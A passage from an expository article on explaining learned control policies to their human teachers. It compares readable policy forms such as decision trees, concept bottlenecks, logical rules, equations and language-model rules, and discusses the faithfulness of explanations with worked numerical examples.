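# Explaining learned policies to their human teachers in natural language

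## What it means to explain a policy to its teacher

A policy is a function that maps what an agent, such as a robot or a program, observes to what it does. In a driving game, the observation could be the car's speed and the position of the next stretch of track, and the action could be a setting for the steering, gas and brake. An expert can write a policy by hand, but this takes a long time, and engineers more often fit one to data. In imitation learning, the data are demonstrations, which are recordings of a person, the human teacher, performing the task. Fitting adjusts the numbers inside the policy until its actions come close to the teacher's in the same situations. In reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and learns a policy that maximizes the total reward (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement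 Learning*).

The teacher usually finds out what the agent has learned by watching it perform, which is a poor method. In the worst case, according to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the teacher cannot predict what a robot has learned to do until after deployment and extensive testing. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) also points out that people without technical training often do not know which demonstrations are useful, or when a policy is good enough to stop training.

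Watching a policy perform may not show its teacher what is wrong with it. Zhu's (2026) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, describes an example from pilot tests with a simulated race car. A language model had written the skeleton of the driving policy, including a term that tied the steering to the car's angular velocity, the rate at which the car is already turning. The term was meant to damp wobble, so its weight should have been negative. But the demonstrations included corners, where a driver steers the same way the car is turning, so training produced a positive weight and the car wobbled more. A teacher who sees only the wobble may well respond with another careful lap, which contains the same corners and so the same misleading pattern. If she knows that the policy steers further in the direction the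 car is already turning, she knows what to correct.

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) argues that a teacher who understands how the learner learns can pick the examples that teach it best. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) reports that participants commonly asked to better understand what the robot was "thinking". Neither paper argues for language in particular, and the robot in the first communicates by gaze. Words are most useful when the teacher needs a quantity or a condition, such as the speed at which the car starts to brake, because a glance or a gesture conveys these badly.

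### A worked example

The structured policies in Zhu's thesis are sparse graphs of named variables and operations. Each connection has a numerical weight set by training. To compute an action, the program fills in the observed variables, multiplies each value by the weight on its outgoing connection, applies the operation at the other end, and continues until every action has a value.

The smallest example in the thesis is a controller that holds a car at a constant speed. It observes only the current speed, and it has two intermediate variables, "desired speed" and "speed difference", and two actions, "accelerate" and "brake". Suppose the car is travelling at 40.

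| Variable | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed | observed | 40 |
| Desired speed | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| Speed difference | 60 − 40 | 20 |
| Accelerate | 0.01 × max(0, 20) | 0.2 |
| Brake | 0.01 × max(0, −20) | 0 |

The value of 0.01 for the last two weights is an adjustment. Zhu's figure has 0.1, which would make the acceleration 2, but its caption gives an acceleration of 0.2. The caption's numbers work out with 0.01.

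In imitation learning the graph stays fixed and the procedure searches for the weights Θ that bring the policy's actions nearest to the teacher's:

$$\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \lVert a - \pi_{\Theta}(s) \rVert$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, s an observed situation, a the teacher's action in it, and π the policy. If the teacher had tended to release the accelerator at 50, the weight of 60 above would have moved towards 50. The weight therefore reflects something about her driving that she may never have put into words.

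A sentence for the teacher can now follow the table line by line:

> The car is going 40 and the desired speed is 60. That is 20 too slow, so the policy sets the accelerator to 0.2 and leaves the brake off.

Anyone can check this by redoing the arithmetic. The teacher can also use it to predict that at 70 the accelerator will be at zero and the brake at 0.1. If 60 is too fast for the road, she knows which number to object to.

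A sentence like this describes what the policy computes, and it is easy to mistake it for a description of what happens on the road, which depends on physics that the policy does not contain. For example, "The car keeps to 60" would be a wrong paraphrase, because the accelerator is at zero at exactly 60, so on a level road with any drag the car will settle somewhere below 60.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

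Suppose the teacher had instead read, "The road ahead is clear, so the car is speeding up." This explanation would be wrong even if the road were clear, because the controller has no variable for the road ahead. It would accelerate by the same 0.2 into a hairpin bend. A teacher who believed the explanation, which a driver might well give, could reasonably decide that the agent needed no demonstrations of corners.

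Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which becomes good at producing what people would say, though nothing ties its output to what the model computed. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the model reached it. If that explanation is unfaithful, it does more harm when it is persuasive.

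*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. It also lists what people use explanations for, including examining the explainer to see whether its internal model is right, which closely fits teaching. The human teacher knows the task better than the agent does, whereas someone who asks a doctor for an explanation usually knows less than the doctor. The teacher reads the explanation much as an examiner reads an exam answer, to find mistakes, so a fluent explanation that hides them defeats the purpose.

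A builder therefore cannot measure faithfulness by asking readers whether an explanation seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of measuring faithfulness by how well people perform when given the explanation. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling good answers from bad, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. That might be acceptable for a user who only has to accept or reject an answer, but it does not help a teacher, who has to change the model that produced it.

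A structured policy does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though its arithmetic is open to inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs testing, and Zhu's system supports their warning. Its users read an English description that a language model writes as a step in generating the policy's code, before the weights have been trained on any demonstrations. The description covers the structure and some constants. In the wobbling-car case, a description written at that stage would presumably have presented the angular-velocity term as damping, as it was designed to be, but training then made that false.

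A short explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it leaves things out and so will depart from the computation for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or within a given region of inputs. This suits teaching. A summary of a driving policy might be accurate on straights and unreliable in tight double bends, and a teacher who knows that can still use it. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls it an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can give different results on different tasks and models. Explanations of the speed controller are easier to check because its whole decision process fits in a five-row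 table. This ease of checking is the main argument for building policies out of named parts.

### One action, the whole policy, or a copy of it

The sentence about the car at 40 explains a single action. A strategy summary describes how the policy acts in general. For the same controller it might read:

> The policy accelerates below 60 and brakes above 60, and does both harder the further the speed is from 60. It responds only to speed.

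The last of these sentences is probably the most valuable to a teacher, and explanations of single actions would not have supplied it. She could read a hundred of them, all correct and all from a straight road, without learning that the policy is blind to corners. A summary of the policy is therefore the better guide to what to teach next, but she needs an explanation of the single action when the car does something odd at a particular moment. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers separates methods that explain policies from those that explain single actions, and adds a group for those that explain sequences of events. He also notes that when a policy is itself readable, the explanation of an action follows from it.

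Many policies are not readable. A neural network with thousands of weights may drive well without containing any part that a person could name. Researchers often train a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that copies the network's choices, and explain the surrogate instead. In Saulières's table of work on interpretable policies, 54 entries learn a readable policy directly and 34 learn a surrogate. Researchers can measure a surrogate's fidelity, the share of cases in which it chooses the same action as the original, but even when fidelity is high, the explanation still describes the surrogate rather than the original network.

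If someone fitted the speed controller to imitate a neural network, "the desired speed is 60" would be true of the controller, but the network might have no corresponding quantity. A teacher who wanted 50 instead would then find no number in the network to change. A good surrogate may be enough for predicting the agent, but the teacher needs an explanation of the policy that actually runs in order to correct it.

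### TEIRESIAS and Clancey's objection

The idea of explaining a program to the person who is teaching it dates from the 1970s. The program MYCIN inferred the likely causes of bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics by chaining if-then rules from physicians. Randall Davis wrote a second program, TEIRESIAS, to help an expert find and fill gaps in those rules. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) calls explanation a prerequisite for this kind of teaching, since the expert must first discover what knowledge the program already has and how it used that knowledge.

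In a published session from 18 December 1975, MYCIN attributed an infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two organisms that should have appeared. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which had fired partly because the organism's broader category was unknown. The expert thought the rule was sound but said MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. TEIRESIAS then listed the rules that might have established the category and marked the clause on which each had failed. The expert found no fault with those rules either, so a rule had to be missing, and he typed one in English. TEIRESIAS converted it to code and back into English, and he corrected the misreadings. On a rerun, *Pseudomonas* was gone and both missing organisms appeared.

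This was a demonstration and should not count as a trial, because Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the expert in the printed session is called "Dr. Davis". But the reasoning behind it holds up. Experts find it very hard to say, without a prompt, what a program ought to know. It is much easier for them to look at a specific mistake, with the rules and facts that led to it, and say what they know that would have prevented it.

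William Clancey found the limits of the approach when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule accurately, but it did not contain this reason, so a student could not learn from it why the rule existed. It also could not explain the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which the authors had entered the rules. Clancey concluded that a rule needs three kinds of knowledge around it: the strategy for deciding what to consider next, the categories that strategy uses to refer to the subject, and the facts that justify the rule. When he asked physicians for the justification, they often could not supply it.

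His objection applies to the speed controller too. The explanation gives the desired speed as 60 without a reason. Unlike the student, a human teacher already knows why cars slow down for corners, but she cannot see whether the 60 came from her own instruction, her demonstrations, or a default that a language model filled in. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recast justifications as design rationales, which should cite what was wrong with the previous version of the model. TEIRESIAS already had a modest form of this. It had the expert type a reason for each new rule and stored it with the author, the date and the patient whose case had prompted the change.

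### The order of work

The builder of such a system has to start with a policy whose parts people can name, or the text can only describe a surrogate. The builder then checks that each variable matches its label, for example that the quantity labeled "speed difference" behaves like a speed difference. Next, the builder writes the text and tests it against the policy's computation. Tests on readers should wait until the text has passed, since people can do well with an unfaithful explanation, as the highlighting example showed. Finally, the teacher uses the explanation to correct the policy. Each correction changes the weights or the structure, so the variables and the text need checking again.

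## Choosing a form of policy whose parts can be named

A builder who wants a policy whose parts have names has to restrict its form. Researchers have tried decision trees, layers of named variables, logical rules, short equations, and rules written in English. Most of these forms leave some part of the policy unnamed, and an explanation cannot truthfully cover that part. The forms also differ in performance. The evidence for this comes mostly from Atari games, where researchers compare the readable policy with a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

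### Decision trees and programs

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the observed features, such as whether the ball is higher than the paddle, and each branch ends in an action. If the features have names, every part of the tree can be named. To explain an action, a program only has to list the tests on the path that led to it. Trees are harder to train than neural networks, which learn through many slight changes to their weights, each of which slightly changes the output. A slight change to a threshold in a tree usually has no effect, but occasionally it switches one action to another.

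VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) avoids the problem by training a neural network first and copying it into a tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and builds on it. The program runs the network on the task, records the situations and the network's actions, and fits a tree to these records. It then runs the tree, checks what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds those actions to the data and fits another tree. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. The later rounds are essential because a tree's small mistakes lead it into situations the network never reaches, so recordings of the network alone would contain no examples of how to recover.

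VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate of the total future reward after action a in situation s. Kohler and colleagues give the weight as

$$w(s) = \operatorname{mean}_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a car's three steering actions have expected returns of 10, 10 and 9 on a wide straight. The weight is the mean minus the lowest value, 9.67 − 9, or about 0.67. On a cliff road the same actions might be worth 10, 2 and −30, which gives −6 − (−30) = 24, so one example from the cliff road counts as much as 36 from the straight. This weighting is sensible but may not matter much in practice. The VIPER paper reported that it produced smaller trees in the paper's own version of Pong. On the standard Atari version, Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size scored about the same.

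This procedure needs many answers. Kohler and colleagues collect 10,000 situations in each of ten rounds, and no human teacher could say what she would have done in all of them. A builder who has only the teacher's demonstrations could train a network on them and query it instead, but the tree would then inherit the network's errors.

A differentiable tree does without the copying. Silva and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2020. Each test becomes gradual and splits a case between both branches, so that the action is a blend of the leaves. Slight changes to a threshold then have slight effects, and reinforcement learning can train the tree directly. Take a tree with a single test, which accelerates below a speed of 60 and brakes above it, and let the probability of accelerating be

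$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1\,(60 - \text{speed})}}$$

At a speed of 50, p is 0.73, so the policy accelerates 73% of the time and brakes 27% of the time. In a larger tree, every leaf contributes to every action, which is too much to explain in a sentence. The builder therefore normally hardens the tree after training by turning each gradual test back into a yes-or-no test. The hardened tree always accelerates at 50, so it is a different policy from the one that was trained, and the builder has to measure its performance again before explaining it.

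Trees that test one feature at a time tend to be large. If the ball and the paddle can each be at any height, the boundary between "ball above" and "ball below" is diagonal, and single-feature tests can only approximate it with a staircase of thresholds. Kohler and colleagues' own method, INTERPRETER, adds the difference between every pair of features to the inputs, so that "paddle height minus ball height" takes a single test. It first drops features that never change. In the game Seaquest this cuts 172 features to 54, and with them the number of possible pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. After the copying rounds, it turns each test of the best tree into an if-else statement in Python and merges redundant branches. A fragment for Pong might look like this, with heights counted from the top of the screen:

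```
if paddle.y - ball.y > 3:
    return "UP"
```

Someone who reads Python can change the 3, or replace the ball with another object, and run the result immediately. Kohler and colleagues edited several programs by hand. For Seaquest, they added one line at the top of the program.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. The differences between features were crucial on the Atari games, where no tree that tested one feature at a time came close to the networks' scores.

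Any tree of this kind handles continuous actions poorly, because each leaf holds one fixed action. The speed controller in the previous section sets the accelerator to 0.01 times the shortfall in speed. A tree with 32 leaves could produce at most 32 accelerator settings, and would need all of them to approximate this formula closely. Structured policies keep the formula, which is a good reason to prefer them for steering and braking.

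A tree of 64 nodes has about 32 leaves. If it is balanced, each decision path has five tests, which fit into a sentence or two, but a lopsided tree could have a path of 31 tests. A summary of the whole policy has to cover all 32 paths, even if each path is short. Kohler and colleagues note that people cannot work through the large trees VIPER tends to grow, but they did not measure how large a tree people can follow. They asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong, and INTERPRETER scored highest on every rating. But Pong needs only a small program, and a teacher who has never programmed would probably find it harder to read than the practitioners did.

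Named features do not guarantee a meaningful test, either. Kohler and colleagues also copied a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize into a program that matched the rule's choice every time. The expert's rule is to apply 27 units after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. The program tests, among other things, whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. An expert judged that the program relied on the right features, but subtracting days from nitrogen makes no sense as an explanation. Subtraction does make sense in Pong, where the difference between two heights is a distance. A builder should probably allow differences only between features in the same unit.

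### Concept bottlenecks

A camera image contains no named features, so a policy that starts from pixels needs a part that extracts them. In a concept bottleneck, one function g maps the image to named variables, and another function f maps these variables to an action:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

Nothing reaches the action except through the named variables, although leakage can still smuggle in information that the names do not cover.

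Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put several bottlenecks in a row and call the result SCoBots. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second applies a fixed set of functions to these objects, which the builder chooses, to compute relations such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The last layer picks the action. During training this layer is a small neural network that learns through PPO, and afterwards VIPER copies it into a decision tree. In the game Skiing, for example, the object layer finds the skier and the flags, the relation layer computes the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag, and a test in the tree compares that distance with 15 pixels. A sentence can follow the same steps:

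> The horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels, so the policy steers right.

The relation layer matters more to the tree than to the network. When Delfosse and colleagues removed it, the tree policies got worse in six of nine games, while the network version got clearly worse in only one. Unlike a network, a tree that tests one feature at a time cannot compute a distance from two positions, so a builder who wants a small tree has to supply the relations that matter. This agrees with what Kohler and colleagues found about differences between features.

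SCoBots compare well with a network that learns from pixels. For some of them, a person removed irrelevant variables and in some games added rewards, so the versions without this guidance make the fairer comparison. Their average scores were higher than the network's in seven of nine games, equal in Skiing and slightly lower in Freeway. The lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Asterix, Boxing and Kangaroo. The agents in these experiments got their object data from the console's memory, which is close to perfect vision. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated detection errors, with 5% of objects missing and positions off by a few pixels. Scores dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but this test used the network version, not the trees. They also point out that a list of objects is not enough for a maze game such as Ms. Pac-Man, because the agent needs to know where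 the walls are.

If the variables cannot be read from the game's memory, someone has to teach g what they look like by labelling example images with their values. An agent in reinforcement learning may see millions of images. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the labels needed to a few hundred or a few thousand. It trains g on the labelled images, freezes g while f learns to act, uses the improved policy to collect new images for labelling, and repeats the cycle. Spreading the labels over the course of learning matters because a beginner sees only the start of the task. If the agent cannot yet open a door, labels from that stage would teach g nothing about the room behind it.

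LICORICE also keeps only a random fraction of the images, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. It then trains several independent versions of g and requests labels where they disagree most. For a variable with categories, the disagreement is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \text{the share of versions that give the most common answer}$$

If three of five versions classify the door as open and two as closed, α is 0.4, and the labeller gets this image before one on which all five agree.

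The policies reached nearly the full reward with 300 labelled images in each of two small grid worlds (DoorKey and DynamicObstacles), 500 in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. An earlier method that labels every image used between 1 and 15 million labelled images. Each of the three measures was necessary in at least one task. Without the repeated cycles, the cart-and-pole policy reached 53% of the full reward. Without the thinning of similar frames, the DoorKey policy reached 78%, and without the choice by disagreement, the DynamicObstacles policy reached 58%.

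A few hundred labels may still be a lot of work for a teacher. In the experiments, the labels came from the simulator and the game's memory, not from a person. Each label covers every variable in the image. DoorKey has 12 variables, so 300 labels mean 3,600 values, and Pong has seven, so 5,000 labels mean 35,000 values. At five seconds a value, a teacher would spend five hours on DoorKey and about 49 hours on Pong. Ye and colleagues also used the vision-language model GPT-4o to label the images. The policies then reached 83% of the full reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. A builder can test this with little effort by checking a sample of labels by hand.

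An explanation of a LICORICE policy can truthfully include the variable values the policy acts on, for example that the door is closed, but not how f turns those values into an action, because f remains a neural network. The teacher can still learn something by overriding a variable. In DoorKey, correcting the value of "door open" was enough to correct the action. If she needs to read or edit the step from variables to action, the builder has to copy f into a tree, as in SCoBots.

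### Logical rules and equations

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, present NUDGE, which expresses a policy as weighted rules in first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and their relations. One of its rules, for a game in which the agent has to fetch a key, is:

```
right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key),
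                not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)
```

In English, the rule is that the agent should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. The main advantage of this form is that rules can be translated almost mechanically. Several rules can lead to the same action for different reasons, and the explanation can give the reason that applied.

Someone has to supply the vocabulary, such as "on right" and "has key". An object detector finds the objects, and a function for each relation turns their positions into a probability, for example 0.3 that an enemy is close by. NUDGE then searches for rules, starting with very general ones, adding one condition at a time, and keeping those whose choices agree best with a neural network that already plays well. If the network goes right with a probability of 0.8 in some situation and a candidate rule always goes right there,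 the rule scores 0.8 for that situation. NUDGE averages these scores over many situations, with a correction so that rules do not score highest just because they are simple. Finally, reinforcement learning sets the weights of the remaining rules.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so the search is guided to keep it manageable. A teacher can easily understand a single rule, but a long list is harder to follow even if each rule is clear, because the weights and probabilities together determine which action is chosen. A sentence such as "the key is to the right" also leaves out the probability behind it, which could be 0.95 or 0.55.

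Published results for NUDGE conflict. The NUDGE paper reports that the method outperforms purely neural agents on two Atari games and three environments of its own, built for logical reasoning. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on further Atari games, in which NUDGE scored −7.2 in Pong, where the paper's own neural network scored 20.4, and 0 in Seaquest. But Luo and colleagues had adapted the rule template from a different game, so the low scores may be due more to a poor vocabulary than to logic. A builder who chooses NUDGE should expect to write a new vocabulary for every task.

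Luo and colleagues' system, INSIGHT, expresses its policy as equations. To locate objects, it applies existing image-segmentation and tracking models to about 10,000 frames of each game and trains a faster network to reproduce their coordinates. A second network, the equation learner, has units that compute squares, cubes, products and sums. A penalty pushes most of its weights towards zero, leaving a short formula that turns coordinates into a score for each action. During training, a conventional neural network plays and explores the game, and the equation learner imitates it. Training on the reward also continues to adjust the network that locates the objects.

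INSIGHT had a higher average score than a neural network with the same architecture in seven of nine Atari games. In a driving simulator, it succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 49% for the network.

The quantities in the equations all have names, but products of them are hard to put into words. Take an action score of 2 × ball × paddle − ball². Whether a larger value for the ball raises or lowers this score depends on where the paddle is, so no sentence of the form "the higher the ball, the more likely the action" is always true. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain their equations, it first gave empty answers, such as that the policy was "complex, involving non-linear combinations of input variables". A prompt that broke the equations down step by step worked better but still produced mistakes. Kohler and colleagues class these equations as not interpretable and suspect that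 GPT-4's explanations come more from its knowledge of the games than from the formulas. The quantities can also differ from what their names suggest. In Freeway, the object coordinates that the policy used were off by about 15% of the screen on average.

### Rules in natural language

A language model can write the rule in natural language, so no translation is needed. The difficulty is making sure the rule influences the action.

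*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) describes a method that alternates between two steps. First, a language model compares the agent's most and least successful attempts and writes a rule that explains the difference. The agent then continues to learn with the rule as a guide. In one experiment, the agent had to get through mazes in which coloured cells hinted at the best direction. After the agent had practised for a while, the model wrote rules such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH".

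To use such a rule, the program asks the language model how likely each action would be under it. During learning, when the update looks ahead to the next action, it picks the one that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_L(a \mid s)$$

Here Q is the agent's own estimate of future reward, π_L is the probability the rule gives an action, and λ sets the rule's influence. Suppose the agent has learned Q values of 0.8 for east and 0.5 for south in a red cell, while the rule gives south a probability of 0.9 and east 0.05. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.65 for east and 0.49 for south, so the agent still favors east. Raising λ to 0.2 changes the totals to 0.20 and 0.48, so the agent favors south, as the rule does.

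After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q and does not consult the rule. The rule is therefore best understood as a summary of advice the agent was given, and the builder has to check how often the agent follows it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed the method for skills that words can only partly capture. A language model that tried to solve the mazes with the final rules alone never succeeded. But all of the final rules contained the correct advice for red cells, and 60% contained the more complicated advice for blue cells. In a study with 50 students, those who read a rule from one maze needed fewer steps in a new maze with the same colour code than those who saw a map of the best moves or got no help. The rules are a good way for a human teacher to learn what an agent has discovered about a task, but she needs another method to find out why it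 turned east in a particular red cell.

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) ties the rule more closely to the action. Its tasks involve allocating scarce resources, such as a limited number of heat warnings per summer. At each step, a language model reads a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules. A small neural network picks one, and the language model derives the action from it. A rule might be to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings remain. A reader can then tell that an index of 107°F with four warnings left should lead to a warning. Reinforcement learning trains only the network that picks the rule. It uses the task reward and a score from a language model, which judges whether the rule is sufficient to predict the action, specific to the situation, and compatible with the action taken.

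The choice among the five rules is the unnamed part of this policy, so an explanation can give the rule the policy followed but not why that rule was selected over the other four. The language model also writes new rules at every step, so there is no complete set to read, and a strategy summary would have to generalize from a sample. In a survey of 40 people, more preferred these explanations than preferred those of a language model that reasoned freely. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it does not settle whether they are faithful.

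### What readability costs

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable policies in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because a fully accurate one would amount to the model itself and make the opaque version unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. Tec and colleagues, who cite her, take the weaker position that readability is worth some loss of performance. The argument for using a network instead is that it needs no vocabulary from the builder, it can represent policies that a small tree cannot, and researchers can always explain it afterwards.

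Tec and colleagues' results from 2025 support both sides. After 2,000 steps of training, their rule-based policy was ahead of PPO in all three test environments. With 100,000 steps, PPO overtook it in the two that involve assigning monitoring devices to patients but stayed behind in the one about heat warnings. If every step of training is a real day with real patients, the comparison at 2,000 steps is the relevant one. If a simulator can supply 100,000 steps overnight, the network performs better in most of these tasks. Srivastava and colleagues' agents learned a single maze no faster than agents without rules but adapted more quickly to new ones. The LICORICE policies, from a 2025 conference paper, lost almost none of the full reward, which Ye and colleagues define as what PPO achieves when it receives the correct values of the named variables. That comparison measures how much reward is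 lost by having few labels, but it doesn't show what a network could have achieved without the bottleneck.

The older INSIGHT experiments are more informative about where a loss comes from, because they include a neural network that sees only the coordinates of objects:

| Game | Equations over coordinates | Network with full input | Network with coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 |
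| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 |

In BeamRider, the network that received only coordinates scored less than half as much as the network with full input. Yet the equations, which also receive only coordinates, almost matched the full network after learning to imitate one. It seems that named variables can be enough to carry out a good policy even when they are not enough to discover it. A less welcome explanation is that the coordinates picked up extra information while the reward was adjusting them. The table covers only three runs per game, with large variation in some games, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

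This also makes the dispute less stark. VIPER, INTERPRETER, SCoBots, NUDGE and INSIGHT all use an opaque network during training, but they belong on Rudin's side because the readable policy chooses the actions afterwards. If the network still chose them, the same tree would be a surrogate, and her objection would apply to its explanations. The experiments with Pong give that objection some support. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the networks highlighted the ball, as they should, but the networks played no better than chance once the opponent's paddle was invisible.

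A builder can therefore put off the decision. The builder should first train a network, copy it into a readable policy, and measure both on the task. If the readable policy performs well enough, it should be the one that runs. If it doesn't, as with Walker2d and Hopper, the builder has to choose between running the weaker readable policy and running the network with explanations that describe only its copy, but will know how much performance the readable policy loses. If a teacher corrects the agent herself, I would value readability highly, because it is easier to recover a few points of performance than to fix a fault nobody can find.

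The drawback of copying for teaching is that the teacher's edits to the program don't change the network behind it, so the next round of copying will overwrite them. The builder has to either store her edits separately and reapply them, or discard the network after the first copy and treat the program as the policy from then on.

### Which form to try first

The table assumes that the builder can detect objects in an image if the policy needs them. It leaves out the method of Srivastava and colleagues because that method's rules guide learning but don't determine the action. Those rules are still useful alongside any of the other forms. VIPER, NUDGE and INSIGHT handle only discrete actions, such as "left" or "jump".

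| Input | Action | Must the teacher be able to edit it? | Try first | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | Discrete | Yes | INTERPRETER program | She must read simple code, or edit through someone who does |
| Named features | Discrete | No | VIPER tree, larger if necessary | Single actions are easy to explain, the whole policy is not |
| Named features | Continuous | Yes | Structured policy | Someone has to design the structure |
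| Named features | Continuous | No | INTERPRETER program | It may fail on hard control tasks, which leaves a network and a surrogate |
| Pixels | Discrete | Yes | SCoBots, or NUDGE if relations between objects matter most | The builder has to choose the relations |
| Pixels | Discrete | No | LICORICE, or INSIGHT if the score matters most | The step from variables to action is hard or impossible to read |
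| Pixels | Continuous | Yes | Object detector with a structured policy | Errors in detection pass into every sentence |
| Pixels | Continuous | No | Object detector with an INTERPRETER program | Errors in detection add to the limits of the tree |
| A situation that fits into a paragraph of text | A choice among a few options | Only by rejecting or rewriting rules | Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning | Nobody can read why it chose one rule over another |

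## Building the policy from the teacher's instructions

A structured policy suits continuous actions and a teacher who wants to edit the result, but someone has to design its structure. In InterPReT, a language model designs it from the teacher's instructions. If she types "slow down before turns", the model might write a policy with one variable for the turn ahead and another for the target speed. Training on her demonstrations then sets the policy's numerical values. The variable names come from her words, or from the language model's reading of them, so the program's terms are familiar to her before anyone writes an explanation.

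### The structured policy as a graph

Zhu and colleagues define a structured policy as a weighted graph ⟨V, P, E, Θ⟩:

- V is the set of variables. Some are observations, some are actions, and the rest are intermediate, such as "target speed".
- P is the set of operations, such as a sum, a maximum or a constant.
- E is the set of edges. An edge runs from a variable to an operation or from an operation to a variable, and no chain of edges leads back to its own start.
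- Θ gives each edge a numerical weight.

The variables, operations and edges make up the structure, and training changes only the weights. Values pass along the edges as they did in the constant-speed controller. For an edge e that starts at x, an operation p, and a variable v that is not an observation and so has exactly one incoming edge, e_v, the rules are:

$$e_{\text{out}} = \Theta_e \cdot x_{\text{out}} \qquad p_{\text{out}} = p(e_{1,\text{out}}, e_{2,\text{out}}, \dots) \qquad v_{\text{out}} = e_{v,\text{out}}$$

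A steering policy that the language model wrote for a simulated race car follows the same rules. The simulator divides the track into tiles. The policy calculates a variable called "raw steer" as a weighted sum of three others: the average sideways offset of the tiles ahead, their average heading, and the car's own heading. The edges from these three variables start with weights of 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. If the variables are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1, the edges carry 0.15, 0.10 and −0.02, which add up to a raw steer of 0.23.

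The rule of one incoming edge gives each variable a single formula, so a program can explain the policy one variable at a time without looking for other places that might change the value. The graph is also sparse, with the number of edges growing only in proportion to the number of variables. A feature with no path to the steering cannot influence it, whatever the demonstrations contain.

Training uses the imitation objective from the speed controller's example, with a loss, or measure of error, that depends on the type of action. For continuous actions, the loss is normally the squared difference between the teacher's action and the policy's. For discrete actions, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action. The loss is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Both losses compare only actions, so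 the objective doesn't require an intermediate variable to represent what its name says.

### From instructions to code

The language model receives general rules, a complete example for a different task (landing a spacecraft), the teacher's instructions, and a description of the observations and actions. It then works through four steps.

1. It lists the variables. Some are inputs, such as the tiles. Others, such as "raw steer", do not appear in the instructions, and the model has to infer them.
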